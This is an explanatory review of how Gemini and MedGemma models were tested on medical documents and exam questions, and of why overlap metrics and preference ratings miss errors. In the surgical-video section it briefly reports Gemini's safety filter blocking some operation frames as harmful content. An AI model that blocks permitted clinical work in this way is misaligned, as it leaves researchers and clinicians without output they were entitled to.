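Med-Gemini-M 1.5 did better with instructional videos. Given a question such as how to relieve calf strain with a foam roller, it had to mark the part of the video that answered the question. The average overlap with the correct part was 43.4%, against 27.5% for the previous best system, and adding subtitles raised it to 65.8%. The model did worse with videos of gallbladder surgery, where it had to judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely. It was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% for an older type of network trained for this task. These videos were short compared with the hours of video Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in. The instructional ones averaged just over six minutes.

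### Documents that doctors preferred

Med-Gemini-M 1.0 wrote the documents that doctors graded. Its base model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, belongs to the generation before long context windows, and each document started from a single short text:

- After-visit summaries tell patients what happened at an appointment. The model wrote 31 of them from doctors' notes. Clinicians wrote the human versions and other clinicians improved them. One of three physicians judged each pair.
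- Referral letters started from 25 outpatient notes in which the doctor had recommended a referral. Clinicians wrote the human versions. Three physicians judged every pair and said which draft they would rather edit into a final letter.
- Plain-language summaries started from 25 abstracts of research reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The human versions came from the people who had written the reviews. Three physicians judged every pair.

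The physicians did not know which version came from the model. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of documents:

| Document | Question | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-visit summary | Accuracy | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| After-visit summary | Coverage | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| After-visit summary | Overall | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Referral letter | Overall | 0 | 2 | 23 |
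| Plain-language summary | Accuracy | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Plain-language summary | Coverage | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Plain-language summary | Overall | 3 | 0 | 22 |

Saab and colleagues conclude from these results that Med-Gemini surpasses human experts at summarising medical text and writing referral letters. This is fair as a claim about which drafts doctors prefer. The evidence is strong for referral letters, because the physicians never preferred the human version. Their instructions also warned that the drafts might misstate the patient's history or the reason for the referral, and told them to weigh such errors heavily.

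But preferences don't measure how often the text contains errors, because a tie on accuracy can mean that both versions are correct or that both are wrong. If a doctor's summary of the invented hospital stay above had also left out the lung nodule and given the old bisoprolol dose, a physician could have rated the two versions equally accurate, and the patient would have been no safer. Measuring errors requires checking every statement against the source, as Williams and colleagues did with their emergency department summaries.

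Doctors can also prefer a document they consider less accurate. With the plain-language summaries, they preferred the model's version overall in 22 of 25 cases but thought the human version more accurate in 13 and the model's in only 10. That margin of three is too small to show that the human versions were more accurate, but the ratings do show that something other than accuracy decided the overall preference. The doctors preferred the model's reading level in all 25 cases, its brevity in 23 and its coverage of the main points in 19.

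For the after-visit summaries, Saab and colleagues tested whether physicians rated the model's version as good as or better than the human one more than half the time. They report a highly significant result for accuracy (p < 0.001), but this is because 17 ties counted in the model's favour. Among the 14 pairs with a preference, the model won 8, about what you'd expect by chance. Even the overall preference of 20 to 10 is only suggestive with the tie left out (p ≈ 0.10 on a simple sign test).

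The coverage ratings come closest to measuring omissions, and they differed between the two types of summary. The model clearly did better on the plain-language summaries. On the after-visit summaries, physicians judged that the human version covered the note better in 15 cases and the model's version did in 11. That difference is small, but the model's after-visit summaries were generally shorter, and a shorter summary can more easily leave something out.

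### Radiology reports and the "basilar ganglia"

Google came closer to measuring harm in a companion paper on medical images, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024). Radiologists compared reports by other Med-Gemini models with the original reports and judged whether each would lead to the right care for the patient. For chest X-rays, they judged that 72% of the model's reports on 306 American cases and 88% of those on 300 Indian cases would do so.

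Head and neck CT scans were much harder. Of 92 reports, 53% would have led to the right care, and the radiologist considered only 17% as good as the original or better. On the 27 normal scans, fewer than half of the reports would have led to the right care. About half of the serious errors were missed findings, and the other half were hallucinations, such as bleeding around the brain that wasn't there. A single radiologist did all the grading, and the model was given only one series of images from each scan. Reading a scan is also a different skill from summarising notes, so these percentages are weak evidence about discharge summaries. But they do measure whether the patient would have received the right treatment, which none of the writing tests did.

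One of the example CT reports, which later became well known, lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", an area of tissue killed by a past stroke. The brain has no "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. Google used the same example in its launch post and highlighted the stroke as something the original radiologist had missed.

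Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the wrong term and told Google. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the company then changed "basilar" to "basal" in the post without saying so, and employees told Moore it was a typo. After he criticised the edit in public, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The caption in Corrado and Barral (2024), *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, now describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and says the report's meaning is unchanged. The research paper still contained the error when The Verge published its story in August 2025.

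The doctors The Verge interviewed were more concerned. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, called the mistake "super dangerous". Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought it was more likely a hallucination than a typo. Google's explanation is plausible, since models do learn common misspellings, and most radiologists would probably guess the intended meaning. But the error got past more than 50 authors and the medical professionals who reviewed the paper, which is still worrying.

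The report also appears to contradict itself, which may be a more serious problem. Directly after the old stroke, it lists "no intracranial mass, swelling, hemorrhage, infarction", and an infarction is the same thing as an infarct. The word may refer only to new strokes here, but the sentence doesn't specify that. A doctor who read only the end of the report would miss the finding that Google had singled out for praise.

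### MedQA and its faulty questions

The most prominent number in Google's announcement was an exam score. MedQA's test set contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and Med-Gemini-L 1.0 answered 91.1% correctly. It did so with the help of a search procedure:

1. The model reasons through the question several times and chooses an answer each time.
2. The software measures how much the answers disagree, using Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attempts that chose option i. If all the attempts agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two options, H is 1.
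3. If H is below a set threshold, the most common answer is final.
4. Otherwise, the model writes three web searches to settle the disagreement, reads the results and starts again, for up to four rounds.

The searches raised the score from 87.2% to 91.1%. Saab and colleagues did not restrict them to authoritative medical sources or analyse the accuracy of the results, so some of the pages may have discussed the exam questions. A hospital that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write letters would not have had this model or this procedure.

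The researchers also checked the exam for errors, which developers rarely do with a benchmark. They recruited 18 American primary care physicians, and at least three answered each question and noted any missing information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. The physicians then saw the official answer and decided whether they agreed with it. Counting only unanimous judgements, 3.8% of the questions had missing information, 2.9% probably had the wrong official answer and another 0.7% had more than one right answer.

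Together, the doubtful questions make up 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions. GPT-4 with a specialised prompting method held the previous record of 90.2%, so Med-Gemini led by only about a dozen questions. With so many doubtful questions, a lead that small is very weak evidence of which system knows more medicine. Med-Gemini's score rises slightly, to 91.8%, when the faulty questions are removed.

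More than 2.9% of the official answers may be wrong. The physicians' choices overlapped only about 50% on average before they saw the official answers, and about 75% afterwards. Some physicians had probably not known the answer, since they were generalists and the exam covers many specialties. Others may have deferred to the official answer even when it was wrong.

Med-Gemini-M 1.5's score for sorting photographs of skin lesions into six types depended on how researchers divided the data. Under the usual division, pictures of the same patient could appear in both the training data and the test, and the model scored 85.9%. When the researchers retrained it with each patient's pictures in only one of the two sets, it scored 78.8%.

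Saab and colleagues warn that higher MedQA scores may not mean better performance on real medical tasks. Settling that question requires evidence from outside Google. Their abstract calls for further rigorous evaluation before anyone uses Med-Gemini with patients. Corrado and Barral also write that such use would need considerable further research, and describe the evaluation of generated medical text as "still in its infancy".

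### Google's tests in 2025 and 2026

Google has since published more medical tests, mainly alongside MedGemma, a series of models that anyone can download. In 2025, a version with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 87.7% on MedQA, according to Google Research's *MedGemma*. That is slightly more than Med-Gemini-L 1.0 scored a year earlier without web searches. In April 2026, Sellergren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, gave results for a newer MedGemma and compared it with Gemini 3 Pro, which Gemini 4 has since replaced:

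| Test | What the model does | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answers exam questions | 95.1% |
| EHRQA | Answers questions about synthetic patient records | 95.2% |
| EHRNoteQA | Answers multiple-choice questions about real discharge summaries | 95.0% |

Scores on these tests have little room left to improve. If 2.9% of MedQA's official answers are wrong, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97%. GPT-4 scored between 95% and 97% on EHRNoteQA in 2024, so the test could already no longer distinguish good models from better ones. EHRNoteQA also has a version in which the model writes its own answers, but Sellergren and colleagues used only the multiple-choice version. Choosing the right statement from five is much easier than deciding what belongs in a discharge summary.

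The only medical documents the models wrote for this evaluation were reports on X-rays and tissue samples, and software graded them. For the tissue samples it used ROUGE-L, which measures how far a report uses the same words in the same order as the original. MedGemma 1.5 scored 49.4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.2. But MedGemma was trained on more than 300,000 similar samples, and part of its training rewarded a high ROUGE-L score, so some of the difference probably reflects familiarity with the usual wording of these reports. Google says an earlier study of the same task found that ROUGE-L agreed well with pathologists' ratings, but a report can share nearly all its words with the original and still give the wrong diagnosis.

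MedGemma's answers can also change with the wording of the question. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, told The Verge that she had shown an earlier version of MedGemma an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. The model found the problem when she mentioned the patient's age and sex, but described a normal chest when she asked only what it saw. Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge that changing a prompt sometimes significantly affected their benchmark scores too. They chose prompts that worked well for MedGemma 1.5 on separate practice data, so a doctor who types a question in her own words may get worse results. They also state that developers should not deploy the model without training it further for the particular clinical use.

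Google has also begun to test AI with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, a system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, in a primary care clinic. AMIE uses Gemini 2.5 models, which are newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the study tested conversation rather than summarising long records. Google has kept AMIE's code and prompts private, partly because people might use the system without medical supervision. Other researchers can test the underlying Gemini models, but they can't repeat the study with the same system.

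## Outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro on clinical writing

Several research groups outside Google had Gemini 1.5 Pro write clinical documents. Rodrigues and Lopes had five models write discharge summaries from the notes of 982 hospital stays. They scored the summaries with nine automatic metrics and had one doctor read a small sample. The model that scored best on the metrics was not the one the doctor rated highest.

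Besides Gemini 1.5 Pro, the study tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, which ran on a single graphics card. The prompt for the three larger models listed the headings of a discharge summary, such as chief complaint, and asked the model to fill them in. Gemini and GPT-4 also did the task a second time, with another patient's notes and finished summary added to the prompt as an example, which was the same in every test. The small models got only three short sentences of instructions because a longer prompt might not have fitted. This makes the comparison between large and small models somewhat unfair, but Gemini and GPT-4 worked under the same conditions.

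### How the metrics work

Most of the metrics compare the model's text with a reference, here the hospital doctor's discharge summary. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report ROUGE as an F1 score.

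BLEU comes from machine translation. Its formula is BLEU = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼, where p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. B is a penalty for brevity. If the model's text has c words and the reference has r, B is e^(1 − r/c) when c < r and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the doctor's summary contains the first of these sentences, and two models write the other two:

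- Reference: She should not restart warfarin before her clinic visit next week.
- Version A: She should restart warfarin before her clinic visit next week.
- Version B: Keep her off warfarin until she is seen in clinic next week.

Warfarin prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. Version A reverses the doctor's instruction, while Version B gives the same instruction in other words. The scores are:

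| Metric | Version A (dangerous) | Version B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 95% | 52% |
| ROUGE-2 | 84% | 10% |
| ROUGE-L | 95% | 35% |
| BLEU | 75% | 0% |

All ten words of Version A appear in the reference, and only "not" is missing. In a longer document, the same error would barely lower the score. A copy of an average-length discharge summary from the test set (2,081 words) that left out only one "not" would have a ROUGE-1 score of 99.98%.

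Models do make errors this small. In one of the emergency department summaries that Williams and colleagues checked, GPT-4 reported that a HINTS exam was positive when it was negative. The HINTS exam is a bedside test of eye movements that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem.

BERTScore doesn't require exact matches. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Restart" and "resume" would nearly match, so Version B would score much better than it would with exact matching. Version A would still score very highly, because each of its words has an almost identical partner in the reference.

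SummaC needs no reference. A model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another compares the summary's sentences with those in the source notes, and a small network combines the results into one score. SummaC could catch Version A if the notes contained the original instruction. But it would probably miss the outdated bisoprolol dose in the invented hospital stay above, because the note of 3 March supports that dose and the method doesn't give newer notes priority. It also can't detect the missing lung nodule, since it only scores sentences in the summary. Rodrigues and Lopes add that it becomes less effective as documents get longer.

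### Gemini led on the metrics, but not with the doctor

The doctor read the summaries of three randomly chosen stays and gave each one marks from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). These are some of the results:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | BERTScore | SummaC | Doctor's marks for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 14.2% | 1.30% | 77.8% | 53.1% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mistral, with extra training | 22.3% | 0.19% | 79.7% | 50.2% | 3, 2, 2 |
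| GPT-4, no example | 21.0% | 0.11% | 81.8% | 51.2% | 2, 2, 2 |
| GPT-4, one example | 22.3% | 0.33% | 82.5% | 53.0% | 3, 3, 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | 23.3% | 0.32% | 82.6% | 64.9% | 2, 2, 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | 30.9% | 3.07% | 85.1% | 57.1% | 2, 2, 2 |

Gemini with one example scored best on all six metrics that compare the text with the doctor's summary. But the doctor who read the samples rated GPT-4 higher than Gemini for correctness in every case, and Mistral also did slightly better than Gemini. On both completeness and conciseness, GPT-4 received 3, 3, 3 and Gemini received 3, 2, 3.

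Three cases can't settle which model was more accurate. If the two were equally good and ties were impossible, one of them would still win all three cases a quarter of the time. The doctor worked in Portugal, and Rodrigues and Lopes acknowledge that unfamiliar American abbreviations may have affected the marks. They call this part of the study preliminary, but it does show that Gemini's lead on the metrics is poor evidence that its summaries were more correct.

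The metrics look unreliable for other reasons too. Llama 2 often wrote repetitive or incoherent text, and the doctor gave it the lowest possible mark on everything. But its SummaC score was about the same as that of GPT-4 with an example, and its BLEU score was four times GPT-4's. BLEU's brevity penalty probably explains the second result. A summary one-fifth as long as the doctor's would lose 98% of its score to the penalty alone (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.02), however accurate it was.

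Adding the example raised Gemini's ROUGE-1 score by nearly eight points, but its SummaC score fell by about the same amount. The example showed Gemini how this hospital's doctors lay out and phrase their summaries. Imitating their style increases the word overlap with their summaries without making the facts more accurate. The example may also have introduced errors. The larger models sometimes added details that were not in the notes, such as advice to follow a "low-residue diet", and Gemini did this more often. Rodrigues and Lopes suspect that details of the example patient leaked into other patients' summaries, which would make this common way of improving a model's output particularly risky in medicine.

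In *Optimizing Automatic Summarization of Long Clinical Records Using Dynamic Context Extension*, Zhang, Fukuyama and colleagues (2024) adapted a small model with a window of 2,048 tokens to summarise long clinical notes. They report that it nearly matched Google's Gemini on ROUGE-L across 200 samples, and they take this result on a single overlap metric as a sign of strong performance. Since Version A also scores 95% on ROUGE-L, similar scores are weak evidence that the two models were equally safe.

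### Facts that were not in the notes

The doctor's main complaint was that the summaries were incomplete. No model reliably included everything in the original discharge summaries. Rodrigues and Lopes think the data caused much of the problem, because doctors often decide on follow-up and instructions only when they write the summary.

Their scores for individual sections fit this explanation. The best ROUGE-1 score for the hospital service that treated the patient was 43.4%, compared with 4.8% for follow-up instructions and 3.6% for discharge medications, which are among the sections the next doctor needs most.

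Scoring a model's text by the words it shares with a doctor's summary can reward hallucination when the notes lack information the summary contains. If the notes don't mention follow-up, a model that correctly leaves that section blank scores zero, while one that invents an appointment will probably share a few words with the summary, such as "follow up with your doctor", and score higher.

### Last of nine models in MedHELM

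In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with eight other models on a much wider range of work. The researchers, mostly from Stanford, assembled 35 tests. Six involve clinical notes, including turning a conversation into a visit note, summarising a hospital stay and writing the conclusion of a radiology report.

Gemini 1.5 Pro came last of the nine models, winning 24% of its pairings with the others, while the leader, DeepSeek R1, won 66%. Their average scores were closer, at 0.67 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Win rates make small differences look large because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. On the tests involving clinical notes, all the models averaged between 0.74 and 0.85, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at the bottom of that range.

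The model's age explains some of the gap, because Bedi and colleagues used version 001 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from May 2024, and several of its rivals came out in early 2025. But GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, and it won 57% of its pairings.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 graded the free-text answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. All three were also being tested, and none came from Google. Models may score their own writing higher, but this probably didn't decide the ranking. The top two models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, did no grading, and Llama 3.3 finished second to last. Also, 22 of the 35 tests had fixed answers, so no model had to grade them.

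Bedi and colleagues also checked how well scores from model judges agree with clinicians' scores, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Over two tests combined, the judges' agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the average agreement between two clinicians (0.43). The researchers conclude that the judges can stand in for clinicians.

The results for visit notes, the only writing task they checked, are less encouraging. The model judges reached only 0.31 and BERTScore 0.25, while ROUGE-L reached 0.45, almost as high as one clinician's agreement with another (0.46). So an overlap metric may track the general quality of a note even though its score barely changes when an instruction is reversed. However, 31 notes are too few to rank the methods, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.67 for the model judges and from 0 to 0.73 for ROUGE-L. The modest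 agreement between clinicians is another reason not to rely on one doctor's marks for three discharge summaries.

### Radiology reports for patients

The most favourable outside result for Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*. The study appeared a year after Google retired the model, but the summaries date from November 2024. Five models each rewrote the same 100 radiology reports in plain language. Two radiology fellows, with seven and eight years of experience, rated all 500 summaries without knowing which model had written them.

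| Model | Both doctors would share it unsupervised | Both doctors found nothing inaccurate or misleading | Rated "accurate" (average of both doctors) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 80% | 95% | 568 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70% | 84% | 93.5% | 694 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 67% | 96% | 1,191 |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 66% | 98% | 1,465 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 81% | 1,712 |

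The doctors would have given 71 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 100 summaries to patients without supervision, compared with 18 of GPT-4's. But when they labeled each summary accurate or inaccurate, GPT-4 did slightly better, so their willingness to share a summary depended on more than accuracy. The shorter a model's summaries were, the more of them the doctors would have shared. Gemini 1.5 Pro's were also the easiest to read by most measures, at about a US seventh- or eighth-grade level.

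The prompts may have contributed to this. Gemini's prompt was a short request for a "concise" summary, while GPT-4's had many more instructions and some examples. Tasneem and colleagues chose a prompt for each model in a pilot study, so they compared combinations of model and prompt. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini had the same prompt as Gemini and still wrote twice as much.

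The two doctors also disagreed about which of Gemini 1.5 Pro's summaries were weaker. Their agreement score was 0.08 on whether they would share a summary and −0.06 on whether it contained anything inaccurate or misleading, which is no better than chance. Agreement scores tend to be low when most ratings are high, as they were here. Still, the other 29 summaries are not clearly faulty, and two different doctors might have arrived at a very different number.

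Tasneem and colleagues did not ask whether the inaccuracies could have harmed anyone, so wrongly telling a patient that a lung nodule has disappeared counts the same as getting its size slightly wrong. Both doctors agreed that the summary contained all the relevant information in 78 cases, so it may have omitted some in up to 22 others.

### Operation reports from video

Surgeons write a report of each operation. In *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery*, Stueker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could write these reports from videos of keyhole surgery, using 15 gallbladder removals and 15 appendix removals. Each model wrote two reports per video, one from a list of the main steps and one by editing a standard report to match the video.

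For gallbladder removals, Gemini described 71.1% of the steps correctly with either template, and GPT-4o described 64.4% or 69.6%, depending on the template. Both models did much worse on the step in which the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and artery, which connect the gallbladder to the bile ducts and its blood supply. Cutting the wrong duct can injure the patient badly. Gemini described this step correctly in 33.3% of reports and GPT-4o in 6.7%. Gemini's description of the step was complete every time, so there was no gap that would have prompted a surgeon to look again.

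The results for appendix removals were similar. Gemini got 69.6% of the steps right overall when it worked from the list, but only 17.4% when the step was separating the appendix and its artery.

Part of the reason may be that the models saw little of each operation. Stueker and colleagues sent one small frame for every 15 seconds of video, and a surgeon can place a clip in less time. Gemini's safety filter also blocked some frames as harmful content, though mostly isolated ones. Showing the models pictures of the instruments beforehand helped. Gemini's accuracy in naming the tool that separated the appendix rose from 50% to 78.6% with the list of steps, and from 26.7% to 60% with the standard report.

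This study also has a human baseline, which the discharge summary test lacked. Stueker and colleagues compared the surgeons' own reports on appendix operations with the videos and found no clinically significant discrepancy in 94% of the steps, compared with 77% for Gemini's reports. The surgeons and Gemini each left out something important four times. The main difference was hallucination. Gemini's reports included 15 things that had not happened, and the surgeons' reports included one. A surgeon who has just done the operation is well placed to notice such errors.

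Surgeons' reports are not always this good. Stueker and colleagues cite a study of robotic prostate removals in which surgeons' reports reached only 72.8%. That study covered a different operation, so it doesn't show that Gemini would have matched those surgeons.

### Questions about eye disease

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Correctness, Content Omission, and Risk of Harm*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4 in spring 2024 on 120 multiple-choice questions from an ophthalmology question bank. Gemini answered 49.2% correctly and ChatGPT-4 answered 82.5% correctly. Physicians using the same question bank averaged 73%. Gemini's score counts two questions it refused to answer as wrong, which made little difference.

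These questions mainly test medical knowledge. They include no patient record to summarise, so they don't test whether a model misreads a record or leaves something out. A model that answers glaucoma questions poorly could still copy a glaucoma diagnosis correctly into a referral letter.

The written explanations are slightly more relevant. Three ophthalmologists reviewed the explanations for 50 of the questions and voted on whether each had certain faults. They judged Gemini's reasoning incorrect in 58% of votes and saw a possibility of harm in 44%. In one case, Gemini mistook malignant glaucoma, a dangerous rise in eye pressure, for the failure of an earlier operation. It recommended further procedures on the surgical site when the patient needed eye drops.

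For ChatGPT-4, 36.7% of the votes were for possible harm, which is not statistically different from Gemini's 44%. ChatGPT-4 did much better on the multiple-choice questions, but its explanations were not clearly safer. The explanations differed significantly only in missing content, where Gemini did better (30% against 42.7%). But Chen and colleagues counted missing content only for questions that the model answered correctly. Gemini answered fewer questions correctly, so fewer of its explanations could be counted as having missing content.

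### Almost all the inputs were short

| Study | Task | Input | Gemini version | Sample | Who or what judged | Result for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and Lopes | Discharge summaries | Up to 7,600 tokens of notes | Not stated | 982 stays, 3 of them read by a doctor | Nine metrics, one doctor | ROUGE-1 30.9%; correctness 2, 2, 2 out of 5 |
| Bedi and colleagues | 35 medical tasks | Varied | 001 | 35 tests | Fixed answers, three model judges | Last of nine models |
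| Tasneem and colleagues | Plain-language radiology reports | About 1,900 characters on average | Dates only | 100 reports | Two radiology fellows, two model judges | 71% fit to share unsupervised |
| Stueker and colleagues | Operation reports | One video frame per 15 seconds | Dates only | 30 operations | Comparison with the video | 71.1% correct (gallbladder), 69.6% (appendix) |
| Chen and colleagues | Eye disease questions | One exam question | Dates only | 120 questions, 50 explanations | Answer key, three ophthalmologists | 49.2% correct |

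Gemini 1.5 Pro's main advantage was its million-token window, and these studies hardly used it. Rodrigues and Lopes allowed 7,600 tokens for a patient's notes, or 0.76% of the window. The input would have filled only a few percent even with the example patient's notes and summary added. The radiology reports averaged under 500 tokens. In MedHELM, five of the nine models had windows of 128,000 tokens, so no test could give all nine the full text of a record longer than that.

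The surgical videos are a partial exception. Longer videos exceeded GPT-4o's context window, leaving 26.7% of the steps in its appendix reports incomplete, while Gemini could process every video. But a series of pictures from one operation is very different from years of notes that repeat and contradict each other.

In Google's own test, Saab and colleagues used very long records but scored only yes-or-no answers. No known outside study has had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a clinical document from more than 100,000 tokens of a patient's record, though the median emergency chart in Wisconsin is almost that long. The model would probably omit more from long records than it did from short inputs, because long records contain more to overlook, and Roberts and colleagues found that its retrieval got much worse in very long inputs.

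## Experiments on long patient records

Researchers have tested other models on long patient records, usually by having them answer questions about the patient rather than write a document. Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized models and compared their performance when given the whole record or only selected parts. The selected parts worked about as well as the whole record, and sometimes better. These results may apply less to the best current models, which handle long inputs much better than the models tested.

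### How a search selects passages

With full-context prompting, the model has to find the relevant facts in the record, and the hospital pays to process the entire record for every question.

RAG adds a search before the model reads anything. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, built a fairly thorough version:

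1. The software cuts the notes into passages (chunks) of 512 tokens, or roughly 300 words.
2. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words, such as the name of a drug, count for more than common ones.
3. A second search compares meanings. A language model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar if the texts mean similar things.
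4. The software merges the two rankings. Each passage scores 1/(k + r₁) + 1/(k + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are its ranks in the two searches and k is a constant.
5. Another model reranks the best passages by comparing them with the question in more detail, token by token.
6. The software puts the final selection in order of date, so that the model reads a timeline.

The two searches make different mistakes. If a doctor asks whether the patient in the invented hospital stay above needs follow-up, only the search by meaning is likely to find the note about her lung nodule, because "repeat CT in three months" shares no keyword with the question. For a question about bisoprolol, the keyword search is more dependable because the name is rare and always the same. The merging formula favors passages that rank high in both searches. With k = 60, a common choice, a passage that ranks fifth in both scores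 0.031, slightly more than one that ranks first in one and twentieth in the other (0.029).

Even with 15 passages, the model receives fewer than 7,700 tokens of notes. If the search misses the nodule, no model can report it.

### Selected notes against the whole record

AlMannaa and colleagues used four sets of questions about MIMIC patients. Clinical experts had written or checked the answers, and the researchers added the rest of each patient's notes:

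| Question set | Questions | Where the answer is | Average record (tokens) | Longest record (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliniQG4QA | 1,287 | One clinical note | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| RadQA | 3,509 | One radiology report | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| EHRNoteQA | 962 | Discharge summaries, often several | 9,000 | 39,000 |
| EHR-DS-QA | 478 | One note or discharge summary | 46,000 | 131,000 |

Most of these records are short compared with the median emergency chart in Wisconsin (98,308 tokens). Only EHR-DS-QA has records close to that length, and it covers 70 patients.

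The researchers tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 7 or 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the notes in four ways. These are the results on EHRNoteQA for QwQ 32B, a model that reasons before it answers:

| Notes given to the model | Written answers (correctness out of 100) | Multiple choice (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 59.2 |
| All except the relevant ones | 27.5 | 60.2 |
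| All | 75.5 | 89.3 |
| Only the relevant ones | 82.0 | 87.6 |

Including the other notes made the written answers worse, even though it removed no information. It made little difference to the multiple-choice answers, probably because the options already indicate what to look for.

The top row also gives reason to doubt the multiple-choice test. Without any notes, QwQ picked the right option out of five 59.2% of the time. A simple explanation is that many of the wrong options are implausible. AlMannaa and colleagues instead think the models had memorised some of the data, but then QwQ should also have been able to write some of the answers. Either explanation would make Gemini 3 Pro's 95.0% on the same test less impressive.

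The researchers then compared the whole record with RAG, using records of at least 8,000 tokens. They tried 5, 10 and 15 short passages, and also a version in which the model received the complete notes that 3, 5 or 7 passages came from. The table gives the correctness of written answers, with the range across each set of three:

| Model | Question set | Whole record | Relevant notes only | Short passages | Complete notes found by search |
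|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | EHRNoteQA | 70.7 | 66.9 | 59.9–61.0 | 70.1–70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | EHRNoteQA | 66.9 | 72.4 | 58.1–64.0 | 65.5–72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | EHRNoteQA | 62.5 | 74.2 | 60.4–73.5 | 67.5–72.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | EHR-DS-QA | 50.3 | 56.5 | 57.6–62.0 | 48.5–56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | EHR-DS-QA | 54.3 | 58.6 | 54.2–59.3 | 50.7–53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | EHR-DS-QA | 50.3 | 51.9 | 55.7–60.5 | 51.2–55.1 |

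Short passages usually worked better than the whole record on EHR-DS-QA, where one note contained the answer. On EHRNoteQA, where the answer could be spread over several discharge summaries, both 7B models did worse with short passages than with the whole record, and complete notes worked better.

AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that RAG outperforms full-context prompting. Their results support this only for a well-chosen version of RAG, since they tried six versions and the best one varied with the model and the questions. A hospital would have to choose a version in advance. Qwen2.5 32B, one of the models tested, was also the grader.

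RAG did less well on questions about changes over time, such as how a patient's condition differed between two visits. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash sort 185 EHRNoteQA questions by type. On the 41 about time, the whole record gave the better answer in 22 cases and RAG in 15, a difference that could easily be chance. On questions about matters such as discharge instructions and mental status, RAG was better in 29 cases and the whole record in 13. RAG could plausibly struggle with time because a search can return three passages from one visit and none from the other.

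### Longer records and repeated searches

Other studies have found no such advantage for the whole record. The most demanding of them used real German records of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) asked 469 questions about 100 patients and compared the answers with the experts' consensus answers.

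The researchers tested ordinary RAG, RAG with repeated searches, and an agent that plans its searches, keeps notes on what it finds and can use calculators for clinical scores. The agent also had a library of written instructions for different types of question, which the researchers gave to the repeated-search version in one further test. All the methods used the same open-weight model.

| Method | Agreement with experts, all patients | Ten patients with the longest records |
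|---|---|---|
| RAG, one search | 71.5% | – |
| RAG, repeated searches | 75.7% | 65.1% |
| Whole record | 75.8% | 61.8% |
| RAG, repeated searches and instructions | 79.0% | 66.6% |
| Agent with instructions | 80.1% | 76.9% |

Overall, the whole record and repeated searches performed equally well. They were also close on the hardest questions, such as whether a patient's full history qualified her for a treatment (about 56% and 57%). These questions depend heavily on events over time, so any large advantage of the whole record in handling such events should have appeared here.

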